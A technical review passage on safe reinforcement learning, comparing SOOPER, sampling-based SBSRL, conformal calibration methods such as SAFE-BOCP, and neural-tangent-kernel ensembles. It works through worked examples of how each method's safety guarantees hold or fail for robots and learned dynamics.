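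The prior policy is safe from the usual starting states, but the exploring policy may reach other states from which it is not. A careful driver can complete a lap safely from the starting line and still crash after taking the wheel at full speed just before a bend. SOOPER has to hand over to the prior policy before reaching such a state, and the timing depends on $Q$, which the ensemble computes.

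Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 2 so far. All the networks predict that the prior policy could finish at a further cost of 3, so the spread is close to zero and the predicted total is 5. SOOPER therefore lets the exploring policy continue. But the tyres will slip at this speed, which none of the networks has learned, so the true future cost is 12 and the episode ends at 14. Raising λ would not have helped, because it multiplies a spread that was already close to zero. If the networks had overestimated the cost instead, SOOPER would only have switched to the prior policy too early.

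SOOPER measures the cost already incurred, so this part of the check doesn't depend on the ensemble. Once that cost reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over unless the estimated future cost is negative. This limits the damage when costs build up gradually, as when a robot lingers in a hazard zone, but it comes too late if a single collision can exceed the whole budget.

Wendl and colleagues also tested a simpler backup policy, a handwritten one that just brakes, on a point-robot task with a smaller goal than the one the prior policy had trained on. It kept the robot within the budget, but learning was slower than with the trained prior policy. Braking is easier to verify than a neural network, but it has the same weakness because it too must start early enough.

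On calibration, Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's spread gave "reliable uncertainty estimates in practice" and point to their experiments, where the constraint held across different tasks, prior policies and disturbances. These results support the system as a whole but are weaker evidence about the spread, because a very cautious prior policy, a generous budget or a well-chosen λ could keep the constraint satisfied even with a poorly calibrated ensemble. A direct test would compare the spread with the model's actual errors, as Singh did for a walking robot, but none of the SOOPER experiments does this.

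The success is understandable even if the spread only ranks the model's errors well. SOOPER uses σ only in the product λσ, so a spread that is ten times too small does no harm if λ is ten times larger. Tuning λ can correct a consistent error in scale, at least in the states where the engineer tuned it. In states that the exploring policy reaches only later, the handover still depends on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong.

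## Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning: one algorithm, two kinds of model

Finding the worst dynamics in the confidence band is intractable, so SOOPER uses a penalty instead, and ActSafe's neural version tests only a few networks. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues prove safety for an algorithm, SBSRL, that draws a finite number *M* of possible dynamics at random and accepts a policy only if it meets a reduced cost budget on every one. The proof covers only draws from a GP, but they also run the algorithm with neural networks.

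### Why one close sample is enough

Suppose the budget is 10 and SBSRL has drawn five versions of the dynamics, which predict expected costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.5 for some policy. If one of the five is close enough to the true dynamics that its predicted cost is off by at most 1, the true cost is at most 9.5 and the policy is safe. The learner doesn't need to know which version is the close one, because all five predictions are at least 1 below the budget. Even large errors in the other four can't make the policy unsafe, though they may make the learner too cautious.

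Let $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected cost of policy π under dynamics $f$, and $d$ the budget. SBSRL requires

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every sample } m=1,\dots,M.$$

Here ζ is the largest error that a "close" sample may have in any state coordinate, at any state and action. The tightening $\Delta_\zeta$ is the largest difference in expected cost that such an error can cause.

Each sampled function stays fixed throughout a trajectory, as under TS∞, whereas SafeMPC's ellipsoids allow for the worst error at each step independently. Prajapat, Zeilinger and colleagues built a predictive controller that samples its dynamics from a GP in the same way, and compared sampling with the ellipsoids on a simulated car changing lanes. The ellipsoids were extremely large after 14 steps and soon became too large to compute. The predictions from the sampled functions covered all 51 steps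 of the manoeuvre, and with enough samples the predicted region stayed on the track.

### The chance of drawing a close sample

Let $g$ be a random function drawn from a GP with mean zero. Its small-ball probability is the chance that it stays within ζ of zero at every input:

$$P\big[\sup_z|g(z)|<\zeta\big]=e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}.$$

The number $\varphi(\zeta)$ is the small-ball exponent, and a value of 3 corresponds to a chance of about 5%. The exponent grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, at most like a power of $\ln(1/\zeta)$ for the squared exponential kernel and like $(1/\zeta)^{d/\nu}$ for a Matérn kernel, where $d$ is now the number of inputs.

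The sample has to be close to the true dynamics, not to zero. SBSRL's GP starts from a prior mean, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. Let $h$ be the difference between one coordinate of the true dynamics and this prior mean. The theorem assumes that $h$ has an RKHS norm of at most *B*. A known inequality for GPs then limits how much less likely a draw is to be near $h$ than near zero:

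$$P\big[\sup_z|g(z)-h(z)|<\zeta\big]\ \ge\ e^{-\|h\|_k^2/2}\,e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}\ \ge\ e^{-(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}.$$

All $d_x$ state coordinates must be close in the same sample. Because the GP draws them independently, the probabilities multiply, and a single sample is close with probability at least

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))\big).$$

The chance that all *M* samples miss is at most $(1-p)^M$. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the paper's Lemma 2, which Vignola and colleagues adapt from Prajapat and colleagues:

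$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The probability is over the computer's random draws, while the true dynamics are fixed. This is an advantage over the scenario approach, a standard sampling method in control engineering, which assumes that the true dynamics come from the same distribution as the samples. The lemma only requires the values of the GP draws to be close to the true ones, so their infinite RKHS norm is not a problem.

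### Tightening, truncation and the safety theorem

For episodes of *T* steps, a highest cost per step of $C_{\max}$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the tightening is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

The possible change in expected cost is proportional to the prediction error divided by the noise, as with SOOPER's penalty weight. A close sample predicts a next state that is off by at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$. At each of the *T* steps, this error can affect at most $TC_{\max}$ of cost.

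SBSRL draws its samples before collecting any data online. After each episode, it uses the new data to truncate every sample, moving any value outside the GP's confidence band to the nearest edge. For example, if a sample predicts 1.4 where the band runs from 0.6 to 1.0, SBSRL changes the prediction to 1.0. If the true value is 0.9, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. As long as the band contains the true value, truncation never moves a sample further from it. An earlier predictive controller, in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024), also used a finite number of sampled functions, but discarded those that left the band.

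The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known *B*, and enough samples for Lemma 2. It also assumes a starting policy whose cost is below the budget by more than the tightening, under all the dynamics that *B* allows before learning. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the budget. One δ bounds the probability that no sample is close to the true dynamics, and the other bounds the probability that the band does not contain them.

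The starting policy always remains available, because truncation keeps every sample inside the initial band. Vignola and colleagues note that safety requires truncation only to that initial band, which follows directly from *B*. The later truncations rule out dynamics that the data contradict, so more policies can pass.

### How many samples the lemma requires

The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates and with the square of *B*. The table shows this number for δ = 0.05.

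| State coordinates | *B* | Small-ball exponent φ | Samples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | about 1,200 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | about 1.5 billion |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | about $5\times10^{15}$ |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | about $1.6\times10^{22}$ |

In the fourth row, the total exponent is 4 × (2 + 3) = 20, so each draw has about a 2 in a billion chance of being close. The last row uses *B* = 10, the norm of the test functions in the SafeOpt audit. That norm alone makes the number of samples unmanageable, even with a tolerance so loose that φ is zero.

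By the same formula with δ = 0.05, 30 samples are enough only if each draw has at least a 9.5% chance of being close, which requires the total exponent $d_x(B^2/2+\varphi)$ to be at most about 2.35. Five samples are enough only if that chance is at least 45%, which requires an exponent of at most about 0.80. For a system with four state coordinates, *B* must therefore be below about 1.08 for 30 samples to satisfy the lemma, and below about 0.63 for five.

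The tightening makes matters worse, because it is small only if ζ is small. In the example with 1.5 billion samples, suppose episodes last 100 steps, the highest cost per step is 1, the noise is 0.1 and the GP's prior standard deviation is 1. With φ = 3, ζ must be at least about 0.06, since even at a single input a standard Gaussian value lies within 0.06 of zero only 5% of the time. The tightening is then at least 12,000, but an episode can cost at most 100, so no policy would meet the tightened constraint.

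Reducing the tightening to 1 would require ζ = $5\times10^{-6}$, which would raise φ above 12 and the number of samples above $10^{25}$. Like ActSafe's episode count, this sample count is far too large to use.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma's bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. A better prior model helps by reducing *B*. Drawing new samples from the GP after it has seen data can also help, because those samples cluster more tightly around the mean. In the lemma's version for this case, a number computed from the data replaces $B^2/2$. If SBSRL redraws its samples in every episode, it must divide δ among the episodes.

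Simulations by Prajapat and colleagues illustrate that data can help a great deal. For a pendulum with one unknown function and 36 earlier measurements on a grid, they calculated that 70 samples were enough for 99.9% confidence. For the car, which had three unknown functions and 45 noise-free measurements, they used up to 20 million samples. In both cases they estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many random draws stayed close to the mean, so the sample counts depend on that estimate as well as on *B*.

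### Exploration as a constraint

SBSRL chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward under the GP's mean dynamics from those that are safe on every sample and informative enough. A policy is informative enough if the standard deviations at the states and actions it visits are expected to add up to at least a set threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy meets this threshold, the learner does no additional exploration. The threshold replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage and SOOPER's exploration bonus, whose weight needs tuning.

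Learning stops when no safe policy meets the threshold. By then the model is accurate for every policy that passes the safety test, and a second theorem shows that the final policy is within ε of the best one that SBSRL could safely reach. As in SafeOpt, there may be better policies that can only be reached by going through unsafe ones.

The second theorem requires $\gamma^3$ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements. With the newer rate for Matérn kernels, this means ν must exceed the total number of state and action coordinates. This condition is weaker than SOOPER's, which needs ν to be three times as large, but it still excludes ν = 2.5 for a pendulum, which has two state coordinates and one action coordinate. The number of episodes in the proof grows with the sixth power of the episode length, as in ActSafe.

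### The Gaussian process experiments

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with a GP on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, following the setup of As and colleagues. The learner had to swing the pendulum or pole upright without exceeding a limit on the pendulum's angular velocity or the cart's position. Only the cart task began with recorded data.

Over five random seeds per task, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A mean-only version, which applied the constraint to the GP's mean dynamics instead of to each sample, violated the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

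These experiments are not a test of the theorem, because the GP implementation departs from it in several ways:

- It uses 30 samples, to match the computation of ActSafe, instead of a number calculated from the lemma. The cart with a pole has four state coordinates, so the lemma would allow 30 only for a very small *B*.
- The main experiments use TS1, which makes a fresh random draw at every step. No sample is then a fixed function, so there is nothing for the lemma to call close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues state that their theory does not cover this scheme.
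- The planner discourages violations with a fixed penalty, so it can accept a policy that slightly exceeds the budget on some samples.
- The researchers found by experiment that a small tightening was enough, and did not derive it from ζ.

They also compared TS1 with two schemes that draw whole functions. A computer cannot store a function's value at infinitely many inputs, so these schemes store an approximate formula for each function and evaluate it wherever the planner needs a prediction. One scheme keeps the functions it drew before learning, as in the theorem, and the other draws new ones from the updated GP in each episode. Both truncate the functions to the band.

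The three schemes earned similar rewards. TS1 and the scheme with fixed functions had no violations, while the scheme that redraws its functions had a small one on the cart with a pole. The reported mean and standard deviation match what would result if one of the five runs had exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13 and the other four had stayed within it. Five runs per scheme are too few to tell whether TS1 is safer. The comparison also kept the 30 samples and the penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover even the scheme closest to it.

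### Five networks in place of the samples

The neural version replaces the GP samples with an ensemble of five networks and trains its policy much as MBPO does. Each network predicts its own trajectories, and the policy must satisfy the cost limit under all five networks. Vignola and colleagues call this version an "empirical heuristic" that the GP theorems do not cover.

The calculation for five samples doesn't apply to the networks, even as a rough guide. Lemma 2 multiplies the chances of missing because GP draws are independent and each has a known minimum chance of being close to the truth. Nobody has established such a minimum for a trained network. The networks also aren't independent, since they learn from the same data.

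The benchmark tests covered five simulated tasks, including driving a race car and controlling a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Before going online, SBSRL trained on data from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy. The researchers repeated this offline training with five random seeds and started five online runs from each result, for 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The comparison included Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER and ordinary MBPO. MBPO enforces safety without accounting for uncertainty, and it violated the constraint on some tasks.

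If the 25 runs on a task were independent, seeing no failures would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 11%. But groups of five runs share the same offline training, which largely determines how good the model is at the start. If the initial quality of the model determines whether a run fails, the evidence is closer to that from five independent runs, which would put the limit at 45%.

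The hardware test used the same kind of remote-controlled race car as the SOOPER experiments. The researchers first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the ensemble on them. To allow for delays, they gave the networks recent measurements and commands as well as the current state, 45 numbers in total. An input of this size is difficult for a GP. The cost was again the collision energy, and a budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres.

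SBSRL then learned on the real car for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. It earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget. As with SOOPER, this is good evidence that the method is practical on a real machine, but three runs are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### What the mean-only comparison can show

Vignola and colleagues also ran a mean-only version of the neural algorithm on the race car and the benchmarks. This version averages the networks' predicted costs and compares the average with the budget. It and SBSRL started from the same offline training. On the race car, the mean-only version incurred higher costs than SBSRL. On the benchmarks, they performed about equally well on the tasks, but SBSRL satisfied the constraint more consistently.

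Suppose the budget is 15 and the networks predict costs of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 17 for a policy. The mean-only version accepts the policy because the average is 12.2, while SBSRL rejects it because the prediction of 17 exceeds the budget. If the true cost is 16, SBSRL has avoided a violation. The rule for combining the predictions was the main difference between the versions, so the experiments are good evidence that requiring every predicted cost to be within the budget makes learning safer than requiring only the average to be.

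The results do not show that any of the networks was close to the truth. If the predictions are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the true cost is 18, and the budget is at least 14 but below 18, both versions accept the policy and violate the constraint. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of using the networks' disagreement from the benefit of being more cautious. If the five predictions were independent Gaussian draws, the highest would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so a mean-only learner with a suitably reduced budget might have been just as safe. Testing this would require a mean-only version with the same average margin as SBSRL but no information about where the networks disagree, and Vignola and colleagues do not report such a test.

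They varied the number of networks on the cart with a pole, with 25 runs for each ensemble size. Five networks were enough to keep the learner safe throughout. Larger ensembles stayed further below the budget but performed slightly worse, as expected when taking the highest of more predictions. The highest of 30 independent Gaussian draws is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for five. A larger ensemble therefore makes the learner more cautious wherever the networks disagree, but it doesn't correct the errors they share.

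## Conformal calibration: a bound on the rate of violations

If an ensemble's spread is too small by a roughly constant factor, a multiplier can correct it. Split conformal prediction picks the multiplier from measured errors and guarantees a chosen coverage for any model, including an ensemble of five neural networks. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it requires the calibration and test points to be exchangeable, a condition that exploration breaks.

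### From measured errors to a multiplier

For an ensemble with mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on part of the data and hold back $n$ other measurements.
2. For each held-back measurement, divide the error by the spread to get $s_i=|y_i-\mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
3. Sort these ratios and take the $k$-th smallest as the multiplier $q$, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where α is the tolerated miss rate.
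4. Use $\mu(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$ as the band for the next measurement.

With 99 held-back measurements and α = 0.1, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest ratio is 7, a prediction of 1.0 with a spread of 0.05 gets a band from 0.65 to 1.35.

The guarantee requires the held-back measurements and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Under exchangeability, the new ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that this argument works for any prediction method. It does not require a kernel, a norm bound or Gaussian errors.

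The 90% coverage is an average over both possible held-back data sets and new measurements. For one particular held-back set of 99 measurements, the coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Lower miss rates require more held-back data. With α = 0.01 and fewer than 99 held-back measurements, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the band is infinitely wide.

### Exploration changes the data

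Average coverage can hide complete failure in part of the state space. Suppose 90% of the held-back measurements come from familiar states, where the band always contains the true value, and 10% come from the edge of the explored region, where it never does. Average coverage is 90%, which meets the target. If the learner then makes half of its trials at the edge, coverage drops to 50%.

A safe learner chooses inputs where it has little data, because it learns most there. Each choice depends on the model and on earlier results, so the new measurement is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The conformal multiplier also can't account for states where the ensemble's networks agree on a wrong answer if the held-back data contains no such states.

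*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correct conformal bound leads to an unsafe controller. The state $x$ must stay at or above 0. In the model, a command $u$ moves the state at speed $u$, but the true speed is $-(1+x)u$, so every command moves the state in the opposite direction. The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and use a constant negative command, which actually moves the state away from the boundary, so all these runs are safe. If the command is −1, each run lasts one second and α = 0.1, the model's error stays at or below about 6.2 in 90% of runs.

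The new controller uses 6.2 as its safety margin. In one version, it requires the predicted speed away from the boundary to be at least $6.2-x$, so it gives a large positive command. This drives the true state down, and every run leaves the safe region within 0.2 seconds. The bound was right for the calibration policy, but the new commands cause errors at least twice as large.

### SAFE-BOCP controls the rate directly

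*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that doesn't require exchangeable data. It searches in the same way as SafeOpt but changes β after every trial, depending on whether the trial was safe. This kind of online conformal prediction uses continuous feedback instead of a fixed calibration set.

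The algorithm keeps a running number $e_t$, the excess of unsafe trials over an internal target rate $a$. After each trial it updates

$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\eta\,(v_t-a),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The next scaling factor is

$$\beta_{t+1}=\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1+e_{t+1}}{2}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and the formula treats values of $e$ below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1. For example, $e=0.95$ gives β = 1.96. At $e\ge1$, β is infinite and only the seed settings pass the safety test.

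To keep the share of unsafe trials at or below α over $T$ trials, Zhang and colleagues set

$$a=\frac{1}{T-1}\Big(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-e_1}{\eta}\Big).$$

One of their experiments used 50 trials, a target of 30% and η = 2. If $e$ starts at 0, $a$ is about 0.28, an unsafe trial raises $e$ by 1.45, and a safe one lowers it by 0.55. An unsafe first trial makes β infinite, so the second trial must use a seed setting. After that trial, $e$ is 0.90 and β is 1.64. One more safe trial lowers β to 0.45, which leaves little margin for error.

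The proof assumes nothing about the function. An unsafe trial can happen only while $e$ is below 1. Each unsafe trial raises $e$, and only further trials, of which there are at most $T$, can lower it. With the chosen $a$, the number of unsafe trials therefore stays below $T\alpha$. The proof requires only that the seed settings are safe and that the learner can tell after each trial whether it was safe. It doesn't use the properties of a GP, so it would also cover an ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues tested only GPs.

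However, the target rate cannot be zero. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any positive α, but the proof works only if $a$ is positive, which means that $T\alpha$ must exceed $1+(1-e_1)/\eta$. With η = 2 and $e$ starting at 0, a 1% target therefore requires more than 150 trials. With 20 trials, a 1% target would allow no violations, but the first trial could be unsafe.

If safety measurements are noisy, the learner may mistake an unsafe trial for a safe one. A second version of the algorithm therefore counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured safety value exceeds the threshold by a margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate of unsafe trials is then at most α. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. This version needs a known limit on how often the noise exceeds a given size, or noise samples from which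 to estimate one.

### Tests with a wrong kernel

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on an artificial function of one variable with a known RKHS norm. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs and used either the correct kernel or one with a length-scale three times too long. The table shows the results for 20 noise-free trials with a 10% target for SAFE-BOCP. Quality is the value of the final setting as a share of the best possible value. SafeOpt's *B* was at least the true norm under the correct kernel.

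| Kernel | Unsafe trials, SafeOpt | Unsafe trials, SAFE-BOCP | Quality, SafeOpt | Quality, SAFE-BOCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | below 10% | about 83% | 84.5% |
| Length-scale too long | above 10% | below 10% | above 87.5% | about 87.5% |

When safety measurements were noisy, SafeOpt with the wrong kernel met the target only if the noise was strong, because strong noise widens its confidence band. SAFE-BOCP met the target at every noise level.

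The researchers also used the film ratings from Sui and colleagues' original SafeOpt paper, with 100 recommendations for each of ten users. SafeOpt, with a guessed *B* of 3, made some unsafe recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe ones within each target. In a simulated chemical reactor with adjustable temperature and acidity, SAFE-BOCP again met its target at every noise level.

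These results confirm the theorem, but they compare algorithms with different aims. SafeOpt is designed to avoid every violation, and it did so when its assumptions held, whereas SAFE-BOCP was run with target violation rates of 10% to 30%. An engineer running SafeOpt can also stop after the first clearly unsafe trial, since it shows that an assumption is probably wrong. SAFE-BOCP's advantage is that it responds to such evidence automatically.

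### How many misses a 1% target allows

SAFE-BOCP builds on adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, which adjusts the width of a prediction band. At round $t$, the band uses a miss rate $\alpha_t$ instead of the target α. The method then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the band missed the measurement and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next band. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the band becomes infinite and cannot miss.

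For any sequence of data, the share of misses over $T$ rounds differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

With a target of 0.01, a step of 0.05, 1,000 rounds and $\alpha_1=0.01$, this bound is 1.04/50, or 0.0208. The share of misses is therefore at most 0.0308, which allows up to 30 misses rather than the 10 implied by the target.

The proof gives a tighter bound on the number of misses for this starting value. Since $\alpha_t$ never falls below −η, the number of misses is at most $\alpha T+(\alpha_1+\eta)/\eta=11.2$, so at most 11. The published formula is looser because it also limits how far the miss rate can fall below the target. Around 30 misses are possible only if $\alpha_1$ starts near 1, where the band has almost no width.

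The 11 misses can all happen in a row. If the band contains the first 989 measurements, $\alpha_t$ climbs to 0.50, so the band is only wide enough to cover about half of the earlier errors. It then takes 11 consecutive misses to push $\alpha_t$ below zero. A robot could come close to this worst case by working in easy terrain long enough for its band to shrink, and then entering terrain where its model is wrong.

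A 99% chance of no violations over the same 1,000 trials implies an expected violation rate of at most 1%, because even a run with violations can't have more than 1,000. The reverse does not hold, because if violations are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 1%, only about one run in 23,000 would have none. However, SafeOpt's 99% depends on the kernel and *B*, whereas the rate bound holds for any data.

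One could try to get the stronger guarantee from split conformal prediction by dividing the 1% among the 1,000 trials. Each trial would then have a miss rate of 0.001%, which would require at least 99,999 held-back measurements, and exploration would still break exchangeability.

For prediction, a long-run rate is often good enough. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share-price volatility, and coverage over two-year windows stayed near the 90% target. A version with a fixed rate failed on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

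*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls average coverage over a stream of data a "weaker guarantee" than ordinary conformal prediction gives on exchangeable data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also bounds coverage over shorter stretches of data, even if the model is refitted along the way, but this coverage is still an average.

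### Bounds for learned dynamics under a fixed policy

For a robot, the band should contain the whole trajectory. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) computes 90% intervals from 100 calibration trajectories, but the coverage is only pointwise, meaning the 90% applies to each element of a trajectory separately.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) cover the whole trajectory. They run a policy from 1,000 random starting states and measure how far a neural network's predictions are from the true states at each step. These errors determine the width of a tube around each predicted trajectory, which should contain the entire true trajectory 90% of the time. They then count how many of the tubes from 2,000 new starting states avoid all unsafe states.

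Even if all 2,000 tubes do, their theorem certifies a safety probability of only

$$\Big(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 40}{4000}}\Big)\times0.9\times0.95\approx 83\%.$$

The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds for every starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Adding up the probabilities of the possible causes of failure avoids this assumption and gives about 82%.

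On a simulated cart with a pole, Ma and colleagues could certify their policy with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the competing policies had a useful certificate beyond 20. But the guarantee does not cover learning. Their method first trains the dynamics model on random actions, then collects more data with each new policy, and nothing limits violations during either stage.

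*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies conformal prediction twice. The first calibration determines when the system switches from its normal controller to a learned safe policy. Since the new switching rule changes the trajectories, the second calibration uses whole trajectories recorded under that rule. The resulting guarantee covers a full trajectory, but again only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

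### What happens when the policy changes

Recalibrating after every update requires running the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) avoids this by widening the old bound in advance, for a robot among other agents who react to its behaviour. If the old policy's data give a safe radius of 0.5 metres, and the update can add at most 0.1 metres to the prediction error, the new policy must use 0.6 metres.

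Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same idea to learned dynamics. They limit how much each policy update may increase the model's error over a trajectory, and add that amount to the conformal bound. After the update, they collect new trajectories and recalibrate. They believe these are the first safety guarantees for controllers of this type that remain valid after policy updates. They derive the limit from how sensitive the system's trajectories are to changes in the controller, so the method again requires some knowledge of the regularity of the dynamics. *Neural Barriers* (2026), which recalibrates continuously from a queue of recent data, also assumes Lipschitz continuity.

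*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) needs no model of the dynamics. The method starts from a safe policy that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 5% of the time and the new policy would take it 60% of the time. If the multiple is 2, the weight of the risky action falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while the other action keeps its weight of 0.4. After rescaling, the agent takes the risky action 20% of the time.

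The method reweights past data to estimate the risk under each limit, and raises the limit only while the estimate stays below the target. The theorem bounds the expected loss by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 when losses are between 0 and 1, the target is 0.2, and replacing one data point changes the limit by 5% on average.

This guarantee still holds after policy updates, but it covers the average loss per action, not a trajectory. It also assumes that the agent's situations come from a stable distribution, whereas a robot's actions affect which states it reaches next. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In a test that designed artificial sequences imitating biological molecules, over 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible without the method. Moderate limits on the infeasible share slightly improved the final designs because the search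 wasted fewer evaluations.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with a high-probability guarantee for the selected policy. The method adds a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate of risk among all candidate policies. But the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of many rounds, and a safe learner needs protection from the first round.

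### Where a rate is enough

A bound on the violation rate is suitable when each violation does little harm and the learner can continue afterwards. Examples include an unpopular film recommendation, a wasted batch in a laboratory reactor and a molecule that nobody can synthesise. A robot's fall also qualifies if the robot is built to withstand it, has sensors that detect it and has a safe behaviour to return to.

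A bound on the rate of violations does not suit a drone that breaks in its first crash, because there are no later flights over which the rate could average out. In medical uses, its suitability depends on how serious the harm is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests new drugs on patients and wants to limit how many of the drugs have side effects. A 10% target over 100 drugs allows up to ten harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the side effect is a mild headache, but not if it is heart failure, because a low average does not protect the patients who receive those ten drugs.

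## Neural networks with kernel guarantees: wide networks, last layers and deep kernels

Conformal methods adjust an ensemble's band after training. Another approach is to build the network so that the GP confidence bound applies to it. That bound requires a fixed kernel, a true function whose norm under that kernel is at most *B*, and a standard deviation computed from the same kernel. A neural network can meet the requirements on the kernel and the standard deviation in special cases, such as when it is extremely wide or when only its last layer learns. The requirement on the true function is always an assumption.

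### Very wide networks

Let θ be all the weights of a network and $\theta_0$ their random starting values. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where the gradient $g(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output at $x$. The approximation is linear in the weights, so training it amounts to kernel regression with the kernel $\Theta(x,x')=g(x)^\top g(x')$. This is the neural tangent kernel.

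The approximation fails when the weights move far. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights and training raises both from 1 to 2, the output is $4x$, but the linear formula gives $3x$. In a network with thousands of such pairs, each weight has to move only slightly to produce the same change in the output, and the products of two small changes become negligible. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) reviews proofs that the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, for suitably scaled networks trained on squared error. The kernel then depends only on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights, and stays constant during training.

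### The variance missing from a plain ensemble

In this limit, one can write down what each member of an ensemble predicts. With noise-free values $Y$ at the training inputs $X$, a trained member predicts

$$\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}Y\;+\;\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}f_0(X)\Big],$$

where $f_0$ is the random function that the network computed before training. The first term is the GP mean under the tangent kernel and is the same for every member. The bracket is the part of $f_0(x)$ that kernel regression cannot predict from the values of $f_0$ at the data, and it causes all the disagreement.

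If $f_0$ were a draw from a GP with kernel Θ, the term in brackets would have exactly the GP's standard deviation. But an untrained wide network is a draw from a GP with a smaller kernel, $k_0$, which contains only the last layer's contribution to Θ. A plain ensemble therefore has the right mean but does not match any GP posterior.

Suppose there is one data point. Let Θ be 1 between each input and itself and 0.5 between the data point and a new input, and let the corresponding values of $k_0$ be 0.4 and 0.3. The GP's variance at the new input is $1-0.5^2=0.75$, and the ensemble's is $0.4-2(0.5)(0.3)+0.5^2(0.4)=0.2$. The standard deviations are about 0.87 and 0.45, so the ensemble would need almost twice the scaling factor to get the same band.

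He and colleagues correct this by adding a random function to each member before training, which takes negligible extra computation. Training leaves the added function unchanged, and its covariance is the missing part, $\Theta-k_0$. Each member then becomes an exact draw from the GP posterior in the infinite-width limit. They also prove that the corrected spread is at least as large as the uncorrected spread at every input.

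In a one-dimensional test with 20 data points in two clusters and networks 512 units wide, the corrected ensemble closely matched the exact posterior, while the plain one was overconfident away from the data. On a year of flight-delay data, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights soon after the training period and better on later ones. They did much better than plain ones when trained on handwritten digits and tested on a different kind of image, but had no clear advantage in a similar test with colour photographs.

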